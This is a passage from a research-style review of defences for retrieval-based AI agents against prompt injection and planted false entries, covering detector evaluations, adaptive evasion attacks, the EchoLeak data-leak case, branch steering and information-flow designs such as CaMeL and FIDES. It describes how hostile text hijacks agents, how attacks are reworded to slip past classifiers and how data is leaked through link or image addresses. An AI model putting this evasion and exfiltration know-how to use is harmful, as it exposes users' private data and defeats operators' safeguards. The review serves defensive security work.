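Abbasi and colleagues' detectors look for hijacked agents in records of tool calls instead of checking entries, but the share of attacks affects precision in the same way for both kinds of detector. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

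Screening only the entries that the retriever returns avoids checking an entire million-entry knowledge base, but false alarms then occur during live conversations. If the retriever returns ten good entries and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector drops at least one of them in 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of questions. Getting that below 1% takes a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The errors would not be independent, however, because a fixed detector gives the same page the same score every time. If it wrongly flags the refund page, the agent will lack that page for every refund question.

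The share of bad entries also varies by source. If one in 1,000 posts from outsiders contains an injected instruction, 9% of the same detector's flags on those posts would be correct, compared with 2% for the refund agent. Screening outside text but not the policy team's pages can therefore be worthwhile even where screening everything is not.

### A detector that reads the question too

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a detector for text like the router instruction, which is legitimate on one page and malicious on another. The detector reads the user's question and the retrieved text, writes brief reasoning, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. It has about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware.

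Rai had a 35-billion-parameter model write 5,233 pairs, each with a question and a retrieved text. In the attack pairs, the hostile instruction was always in the retrieved text. A 120-billion-parameter model from a different family then labelled every pair without access to the first model's label. The two models agreed on 95.0% of the pairs, and Rai trained the detector only on those.

The main test used 659 pairs that Rai had kept out of training, drawn from the same source. A second test used 120 matched cases, each of which put the same sentence into two texts. The sentence was ordinary documentation in one text and hijacked the assistant in the other. A detector got credit for a case only if it labelled both texts correctly.

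| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Both halves of a matched case right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI v2, a public classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's general safety model | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt Guard 86M, Meta's injection detector | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| nokast's base model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |

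Prompt Guard flags most text that contains any kind of instruction, so it ranks second on recall but last on the matched cases, where it flags the harmless half as well as the hostile half.

The table makes the question's contribution look clearer than it is. Rai gave the other public detectors only the retrieved text, but that text includes what surrounds the sentence, which is how ProtectAI's classifier could get more than half the cases right. When Rai blanked out the question, nokast-secureRAG still had 98.7% recall and a 3.8% false-alarm rate on the main test. Rai concludes that the question helps mostly in ambiguous cases, which is plausible, but the experiment did not score the 120 matched cases separately with the question removed. Part of nokast-secureRAG's lead over ProtectAI may come from training on text by the same model that wrote the test text. The labels are also open to doubt,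 because the larger model had disagreed with at least one label in roughly half of the matched cases.

A false-alarm rate of 2.6% is also high for live use. If the system screened ten good entries separately for each question, it would drop at least one of them in about 23% of questions. Each check takes around 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on its own, but running many at once cuts the average to 0.037 seconds.

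Rai then tried the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, the attack that plants fluent false answers. It flagged 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% for the untrained base model and none for the keyword filter. Rai attributes this to the lack of instructions in these passages. The detector learned to judge whether an instruction in the text conflicts with what the user wants, and a passage that gives the wrong number of episodes for a television series contains no instruction. Training also seems to have replaced the base model's vague tendency to flag odd text with a narrower sensitivity to commands. The planted 45-day refund page would pass for the same reason. One of Rai's four categories of training attack is called "poisoning", but its examples also contained instructions.

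### What happened when others retested public detectors

The best results above come from tests that resemble the training data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three public detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, so that each flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds fixed and changed the attacks.

In the most informative experiment, Biswas placed mildly worded instructions, which would change the model's output but mentioned nothing harmful, inside ordinary documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, ProtectAI gave them an average score of 0.070, the larger Prompt Guard 0.005 and the smaller one 0.003. ProtectAI had given the same instructions 0.523 when they stood alone. To check whether length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral filler. ProtectAI's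 score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the filler, so the document's content lowered the score rather than the added length.

With the original thresholds, the three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the instructions that overrode the model's task, and flagged 40%, 15% and 3% of the clean documents. When Biswas reset the thresholds to allow false alarms on only 1% of clean documents, the miss rates rose to 99%, 96% and 100%. For planted scams and misinformation, ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard missed 98% and 68%. About four in ten of the injections worked on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and those the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

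The missed attacks scored near zero, so a review queue for borderline scores would not contain them. Biswas notes that these low scores follow partly from the thresholds, which were as low as 0.004. The test documents were also very short, with a median of 19 tokens including the attack, so the results may not apply to a full wiki page.

Liu's broader retest covers fifteen detectors on three benchmarks, and its results are less uniform. AgentDojo simulates an agent doing office, banking and travel tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers. For the first two, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model to get outputs certain to be clean, then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data. The table gives the share of injections that some of the detectors caught when Liu allowed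 false alarms on 1% of clean texts.

| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

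Most of the fifteen detectors missed most injections on each benchmark, though the newest ones built for agents did much better on the two agent benchmarks. Prompt Guard 2's row also shows why Biswas found that it detected almost no attacks. Biswas took the attacks from BIPIA, where Liu's figure is low too. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly and resemble the direct prompts that older detectors were trained to catch.

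Liu attributes the ranking to the form of the training text. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks in Liu's test. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't, so training on the same instructions did not help. Horizon-Labs trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no benchmark attacks in the public datasets it used. A company therefore learns more from running a detector on its own entries than from a vendor's benchmark score. Liu set each threshold on the same clean texts used for the test, which somewhat inflates every detector's results.

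The classifiers in these tests raised false alarms on very ordinary text. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had changed. At default thresholds, ProtectAI v2 flagged at least one clean output in 69% of AgentDojo's tasks and PIGuard did so in 60%, which would have stopped those tasks.

In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how detectors affect task completion in a running agent based on GPT-4o-mini. With no defence, the agent completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when it wasn't under attack, and attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time. ProtectAI's detector cut attack success to 6.8% and task completion without an attack to 40.6%. PIGuard cut them to 0.9% and 43.3%. During attacks, the agent completed only 16.4% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, against 48.3% with no defence, which suggests that attacks failed partly because the agent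 was doing less overall. Wen and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but Liu's false-alarm figures are consistent with their results.

### Gates between the retriever and the model

In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026), Ghadamyari and Habibi tested a detector as one layer among several. They used Kev-4B, a "decision model" that takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a score for each answer without generating text. Their gate scores every retrieved page on whether it instructs an AI and whether someone engineered it to mislead, and drops the page if either score is too high.

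In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from the top five passages retrieved from a collection that included 1,000 forum-style pages with planted instructions, harmless marker strings and the like. With only a warning in the prompt, 27.9% of attacks succeeded. Cleaning the pages and asking the model to cite its sources cut that to 13.6%. Adding the classifier gate cut it to 5.7%, and the share of ordinary questions that got a responsive answer stayed within about a percentage point. The gate took 76 milliseconds per passage. It dropped 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers, but all those pages came from eight templates, so they tested a narrow range of wording.

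Lowering the drop threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 cut attack success further, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but raised false alarms on the how-to pages from 2.2% to 27.4%. If hostile pages and how-to pages were equally common, the change would be justified only if preventing one attack were worth losing about nine how-to pages. If how-to pages outnumbered hostile ones by a hundred to one, preventing one attack would have to be worth losing about 900.

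Ghadamyari and Habibi also compared large language models as judges. Llama-3.3-70B was better than Kev at telling attacks from harmless passages, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.94, and it cut attack success to 0.4%. But it flagged 18.3% of the how-to pages and cost about ten times as much per passage. Nearly all its scores were 0 or 1, so an operator has little room to adjust the threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

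A company that strips formatting during ingestion should run the check before that step, because Kev separated attacks from other pages better on raw HTML than on extracted text (AUROC 0.94 against 0.87). Cleaning can also make attacks more effective. Attackers had broken up some instructions with invisible characters, and only 1 of 109 such attacks worked on uncleaned pages, because the characters also disrupted the model's reading of the instructions. After cleaning removed the characters, 35 of 109 worked.

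A separate test used clickbait pages written by a language model. When two thirds of the candidate pages were fake, 28% of answers were correct, compared with 84% when none were. Removing fakes from only the top ten results left the model with less than one page per question on average, and accuracy was 23%. Screening every candidate before choosing the top ten raised accuracy to 83%. The screening worked because generated clickbait has a recognisable style, which an otherwise ordinary page with one wrong number lacks.

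### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Every recall figure so far comes from attacks that were not written to beat the detector being tested. A determined adversary would rewrite the text until it passed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way and exceeded 90% attack success against most of them, although earlier evaluations had found success rates near zero for most. Four of these defences were detectors. An automated search proposed a text, received the detector's score and verdict, and tried again. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

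Many of the successful injected texts showed no clear intention to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag such texts out of context without many more false alarms. This problem is greatest for runbooks, because legitimate runbooks consist of instructions. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a red-teaming competition, taken together, succeeded every time.

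Two of the newer studies found that rewording injections to evade a classifier also made them less effective. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections as innocuous prose, which raised the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate from 59% to 99%. But the reworded text no longer addressed an AI, and its success rate against the target model was 15.4%, down from 38.5% for the originals. Ghadamyari and Habibi gave a 70-billion-parameter model their gate's scores and the target's answers, and let it rewrite each of 200 attacks up to eight times. Every rewritten page scored below the gate's lower threshold of 0.35, but only 3.5% of the attacks worked, compared with 6.5% in the original wording.

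These results conflict with those of Nasr and colleagues less than they seem to, because eight attempts by one model is a small budget and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large ones. Newer evidence also suggests that more capable attackers succeed more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents search for working injections, sharing notes and their best attempts. Fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public red-teaming contest worked on recent Gemini models. The swarms still found injections that worked on the most robust models tested, and every model's resistance fell markedly as the attacking agents became more capable. Kurakin and colleagues attacked models with separate defences such as detectors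 switched off, so the study doesn't measure how much a detector would have helped.

How well a classifier protects a knowledge base depends heavily on how many attempts an adversary gets and what they can learn from each. Anyone can download ProtectAI's classifier or Prompt Guard and test wordings in private, so a company that uses one unmodified should assume that a careful adversary has already found wording that gets past it. Wiki contributors usually can't see a private detector's scores. The company can keep those scores hidden and treat repeated rejections from one account as a warning sign.

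### What a cheap filter still removes

The usual reply to these results is that most attackers don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues accept this in part, calling detectors useful but limited components that can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Rai cites a measurement of the live web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, that confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. A program that removes hidden text would stop many of those without a classifier. In the gate experiment, a very simple trained filter based on word frequencies, applied after cleaning, cut attack success from 13.6% to 10.6% and flagged 1.1% of the how-to pages. That false-alarm rate is optimistic because the filter was trained on the same page templates.

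I find this reply convincing for text from outsiders but much weaker for a whole knowledge base. If 10 entries in a million are bad and a detector catches 80% of them, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.04% for at least 2% of its flags to be right. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on Liu's agent benchmarks, flagged none of 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but that sample is too small to show a rate below 0.04%. The detector flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 clean τ-bench outputs and 1.1% of 7,504 ordinary emails, web pages and software documents. If one in 1,000 outside posts is bad, 80% recall and a 1.1% false-alarm rate would still make about 7% of flags right, which is enough for the refund agent.

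False alarms do much less harm when a person checks the text, as with Wikipedia's flagged edits, so holding an outsider's flagged post for review is better than deleting it.

A filter also should not be the only protection for a payment or a secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes testing nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to try to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it. Because this code checks the output, it doesn't matter how innocent the attacker's input looks.

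## Limiting the actions and data flows that a retrieved entry can cause

The application code that survived 15,000 attacks checked only what was about to leave the system. Designers of other defences follow a similar principle. They assume that some bad entries will reach the model and that it will sometimes obey them, so they limit what can happen next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that describes several such designs. These designs deliberately prevent the agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. A support agent that can refund an order only to the card that paid for it is less versatile than one that can pay anybody, but an attacker gains much less by planting an entry in its knowledge base.

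### Three conditions for a leak

An adversary can use an entry to steal private data if the agent can read that data, takes in text the adversary wrote, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The retailer's support agent meets all three conditions, because it reads customers' orders, searches a knowledge base that includes old tickets, and sends email.

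The theft requires private data, untrusted text and an outward channel, so removing any one of them prevents it. The retailer can limit the private data by letting the agent load only the order of the customer who is writing, and by having the retriever skip entries that this customer has no right to see. Xu and colleagues' survey of secure RAG treats access control as a separate layer of defence because detecting injections does not by itself stop anyone extracting private knowledge. The retailer can limit untrusted text by leaving old tickets out of the knowledge base, but then the agent can't learn from those past cases. Outward channels are usually the easiest to restrict, provided the operator has found all of them.

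### EchoLeak and later disclosures

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a worker's own company data, met all three conditions. The security firm Aim Security found a way to exploit this, named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. EchoLeak extends older attacks in which, according to Willison, an attacker's text gets the model to look up private data and write it into the address of a link in its answer. The link points to the attacker's server, which receives the data when somebody clicks. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that EchoLeak let attackers make Copilot send the data with no action by the user.

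Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11, 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not have patched the flaw themselves in the five months between the report and the fix.

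Microsoft classifies EchoLeak as injection in the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*. Injection is a broad class in which one component passes text to another without neutralising the parts that the other will act on. EchoLeak seems to fit that description twice, because an outsider's text reached the model and the model's answer then reached the program that displays it, both without being neutralised. The display is easier to guard, because a program can drop every link to an unknown address without judging whether the text around it is hostile.

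Confirmed cases from 2026 are harder to find. STAR Labs (2026) lists another information-disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, from March, with no known exploits. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published on May 7, covers one in Copilot's Business Chat. "Information disclosure" includes any exposure of data to the wrong person, even through ordinary access-control mistakes, so neither report is enough to confirm a second leak through a retrieved entry.

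### Closing the way out

Ordinary settings can restrict most of the ways an agent can send data out. The email tool can accept only the address on the customer's order, and the chat window can show links only to the retailer's own site. The window should also block remote images, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, and that request sends out any data in the image's address. A list of allowed addresses also stops leaks that involve no injected instruction, such as when an adversary's address has replaced the accountant's and the agent sends the weekly refund list to it. The list fails if it includes a site that will pass data on, such as a file-sharing service where anyone can open an account.

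Limiting an agent to read-only tools prevents payments and emails, but the agent can still leak data. Fetching a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain a customer's details. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested injected text that told agents to open an attacker's address with a read-only tool. Undefended agents did so in 85 of 168 trials. Two published defences, Progent and IPIGuard, let listed read-only tools run freely, and the attack worked in 21 trials against Progent and 69 against IPIGuard. It never worked against CapLite, which checks the destination of every read.

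### Writing the plan before reading the entries

A more ambitious approach than limiting single tools is to change how the agent decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an entry that takes it over can only make it return a bad answer.

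CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, builds on this idea, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out how it works. It would handle a refund like this:

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that looks up the order, searches for the refund rule, extracts the number of days, compares that with the days since delivery, pays if the order qualifies, and emails the customer.
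2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program reaches the refund page, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and asks for a number.
4. The interpreter stores the number with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses it.

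If an adversary has planted an instruction on the refund page to email customer details to an outsider, the instruction gets no further than step 3. The model that reads it cannot send email, and its output to the interpreter must be a number.

Dividing the models does not protect the values they pass along. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. People who post in the channel cannot add steps to the plan, but they can supply a false address. With the records in step 4, a policy can refuse to send a message when the recipient's address came from an untrusted source.

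CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, while CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. If the retailer required the program to check the delivery date before issuing a refund, CaMeLoT would reject any plan with a path that skips the check. It then sends that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. It handles loops cautiously, so it also rejects some safe plans.

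Separating planning from reading fails when the user asks the agent to follow a document, which is routine for agents that work from runbooks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that said to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read instructions from the file and carried them out one by one, and two attacks succeeded.

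### Refund calls checked against labels

Microsoft's FIDES keeps similar records in the form of labels, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define precisely. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. Data made from x and y takes the stricter label in each respect:

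integrity(x, y) = T if both x and y are T, otherwise U

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its prompt, since the software can't tell which parts influenced it. FIDES then allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if its label is T, and allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The search returns the policy page, which gives 30 days, and another customer's old ticket, which mentions 45 days and contains an adversary's order to send customer details to an outsider. The retailer has assigned these labels:

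| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | T | The customer and support staff |
| The order record | T | The customer and support staff |
| The policy page | T | Anyone |
| The other customer's ticket | U | Support staff |

The rules give these results for four calls that the agent might attempt:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay the refund, after the planning model has read the ticket | Refused, because T combined with U gives U |
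| Pay the refund, after the planning model has read everything except the ticket | Allowed |
| Email the order record to the outsider | Refused, because the outsider is not among its readers |
| Email the customer an answer that quotes both the order and the ticket | Refused, because only support staff may read both |

The software refuses the payment in the first row whatever the ticket contains, so a customer who sent a harmless ticket on day 20 would be denied a refund that the policy allows. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model read the contents and return an answer of a fixed type.

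The operator can also relax the rule for answers that carry very little information. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept a yes or no extracted from untrusted text, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. This exception is risky for refunds, because whether the customer qualifies is a yes-or-no question, and an adversary who controls the answer controls the payment.

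### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, some of which take place in the messaging app Slack. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded. The percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking show what that cost:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
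|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

FIDES lets the agent complete many of the tasks that the bare rules block, except in travel, where the ordinary agent could already use many tools without breaking a rule. The biggest losses in completed tasks are in banking and Slack, where the agent often has to read something before it can know what to do. An agent handling refunds often has to do the same. A stronger model helps, and with OpenAI's o1 FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that some attack in the benchmark targets. A company could not expect to have labels this good, because it has to guess which fields an adversary will use.

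CaMeL has completed fewer tasks in other groups' tests, though it blocked nearly all attacks. Wen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini and found no successful attacks, but it completed only 30.0% of the tasks, less than half the undefended agent's share, and used about seven times as many tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Across the 15 mostly small open models in the CapLite study, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and completed 24.9% of tasks, against 59.4% with no defence.

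*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of completed tasks comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at writing plans. Better planning may recover the tasks that fail because the programs don't run. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the share of such failures fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew, though the CapLite study found no clear trend across all 15 models. But better planning doesn't change what CaMeL's policies forbid. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as with the policies off. Many of the tasks were impossible under the policies.

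Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a secret value decides whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the change happens. When the program skips the change, the unchanged variable still reveals something about the secret but remains labeled public. Their system closes such gaps with a proof checked in the language Lean.

### Asking a person

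Counting every refused call as a failed task is arguably unfair, because a real agent could ask a user for approval. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools in Visual Studio Code without asking and requests approval for other calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many approvals agents need. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. FIDES, which asks only when a call breaks a rule, needed about 19. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES 50.1%.

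Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the labels and rules and can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted, so an email listing ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. This suits a to-do list from a colleague, but it could be dangerous with a planted runbook, because a user who skims the page and endorses it also approves any harmful step they missed.

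These counts assume that people approve good calls and stop bad ones. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, where people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. They recommend showing where the data came from, which would matter more in the refund example than the number of requests. A clerk who sees "Refund $60?" has little reason to refuse. If the request also shows that the order arrived 40 days ago and that the 45-day limit came from an old ticket, a clerk who knows the policy will probably notice that the limit is wrong. Confirmation is one of the few measures of this kind that can catch a false figure, but only if the clerk knows the right one.

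### Newer designs and what they give up

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys keeps more of the agent's flexibility. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A short-lived worker agent reads the tool's output and returns only those fields, so the main agent never sees the rest. If the worker tries to call a tool that changes something, a separate model checks whether the call fits the user's request. That model sees the request and the earlier calls but not the untrusted text. If it rejects the call, another model removes anything in the text that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

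Keeping raw text away from the main agent matters because an injected instruction otherwise stays in the prompt for every later decision. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first call and 15.4% when it arrived in the second. With AgentSys, 0.78% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and roughly half as many as CaMeL.

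The evidence for this security comes from tests, and no rule makes an attack impossible. An automated attacker that refined its text after each failure raised the success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still hold an instruction. A number field can't, but it can hold a wrong number, such as 45 instead of 30. The checking model would not catch that error, because it reviews only the workers' calls and the main agent makes payments itself.

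CapLite gives up flexibility for a firmer guarantee. The model commits to all its payments, emails and other changes before reading any tool result, and ordinary code allows each one only if its recipient, amount and similar details appear in the user's request or the user confirms them. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues derived CapLite's rules from the tools' descriptions because small models proved unreliable at writing their own. When the agent's model wrote the policies for Progent, attacks got through on 14 of 15 models. CapLite used about a fifth of CaMeL's tokens and completed 28.1% of tasks, a little more than CaMeL and less than half the share completed with no defense. A customer who asked an agent using CapLite for a refund without giving the order number and amount would have to confirm them.

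### A false figure in a permitted refund

Suppose an adversary uses a stolen staff account to change the refund window on the policy page itself to 45 days, and a customer asks for a refund on day 40. The page has a trusted label, the agent follows the plan that the privileged model wrote, the money goes to the customer's own card, and the amount matches the order. The flow rules therefore don't stop the agent from paying the refund.

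Researchers who study agents that operate a computer's screen call a version of this "branch steering". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes plans with several branches written in advance. An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can fake what the agent sees, such as a button, to send it down the branch the attacker prefers. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built 101 tasks to measure how often these attacks work. They succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against a plain two-model design. Limiting in advance what each branch could do, and to which destinations, cut the attacks' success rate to zero and kept 97% of the ordinary performance.

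The equivalent for refunds is a payment tool that rejects any refund after day 30, whatever the agent has read. The 45-day page could then not cause a late refund. However, somebody would have to update both the page and the tool's code whenever the refund period changed. Keeping a rule in two places is reasonable for a few rules that involve money, but not for a whole knowledge base.

CaMeL's designers set a similar limit. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's evaluation altered a file that the user had told the agent to use for a payment, and the designers put that case outside the threats CaMeL addresses. Garby and colleagues' own system failed only twice in 1,296 attacked runs, both times on this case. They call this the semantic limit of information-flow defences. The user has told the agent to trust the document, so the only remaining question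 is whether its contents are genuine.

Supporters of labels can reply that a policy may demand trusted sources for the values behind a consequential action. Costa and colleagues mention this stricter option, and Nikolaou and colleagues write such a rule for payments:

always: send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

A value is "tainted" if it came from an untrusted source. The rule works against a bank account number planted on a supplier's page, provided the operator labels that page untrusted. For refunds, the rule as written checks the wrong values. The recipient is the card on file and the amount comes from the order, so the 45 from the old ticket affects only whether the refund is paid. The rule also has to cover the values in the program's conditions so that a figure from an old ticket can't trigger a refund.

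Even the wider rule accepts both the 45-day page saved from a stolen account and the 14-day page that the policy team forgot to delete, because both come from a source the retailer trusts. Labels are only as accurate as the source records behind them, and even with perfect records the rule would accept the 14-day page, because the policy team did write it.

That page also causes harm without prompting any action that a rule could stop. When a customer writes on day 20, the agent reads the 14-day limit and replies that the order no longer qualifies. It makes no payment and sends no private data. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential unless the operator decides otherwise, and CapLite leaves the final answer and the wording of messages unrestricted. Stopping that reply would require checking whether the 14-day figure is true.

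## Why a plausible false entry is hard to recognise

Nothing on the 14-day refund page looks wrong. The policy team wrote it in the usual format, and many shops really do give 14 days. The page is false only because the retailer now gives 30 days, which the page itself doesn't reveal. A detector that reads nothing else faces a difficulty that better training cannot remove:

1. A detector that sees only an entry's text gives the same text the same verdict wherever it appears.
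2. The same text can be true of one company or year and false of another. "Customers may return goods within 14 days" was true of this retailer a few years ago and may be true of a competitor today.
3. Such a detector is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. To be right in both, it needs evidence from outside the entry.

Evidence about whether an entry is true can come from what a language model learned in training, other entries, the record of who wrote the entry, or a real-world check, such as phoning the policy team.

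The first step holds even for a detector that is partly random. If it flags the 14-day sentence with probability v, it flags a share v of both the false and the true copies, so its recall on this text equals its false-alarm rate. Giving the detector the user's question as well doesn't help, because the question doesn't contain the answer. nokast-secureRAG takes both as input, and it still passed nearly all of PoisonedRAG's fluent false passages. The wiki's edit history might help, but a detector that uses it is no longer judging the text alone.

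The second step needs a qualification, because some sentences are false in every knowledge base. A page that gives the human brain 97 billion neurons is wrong anywhere, since the usual estimate is 86 billion. A sentence about a refund period would also be true or false in every knowledge base if it named the retailer and the date. A detector could give such sentences one fixed verdict and be right, but it would need the relevant facts, which are also outside evidence. A detector built on a large language model has access to many general facts but almost no information about one retailer's refund period.

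### Traces that false texts leave

False texts often differ from true ones in ways unrelated to the disputed fact, such as odd wording or self-contradiction. A detector that picks up these differences can do well on average, even though it cannot tell a true text from an identical false one.

This objection is fair when forgeries are crude. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* reports that a simple filter for unusual wording separated earlier planted passages from ordinary text with an AUROC of at least 0.9, and presents a newer kind of passage that avoids this weakness. The gate that removed generated clickbait also relied on style. Undue influence on the model's answer could also be a sign of a false entry, but a true page has just as much influence when it is the only one that gives the refund period.

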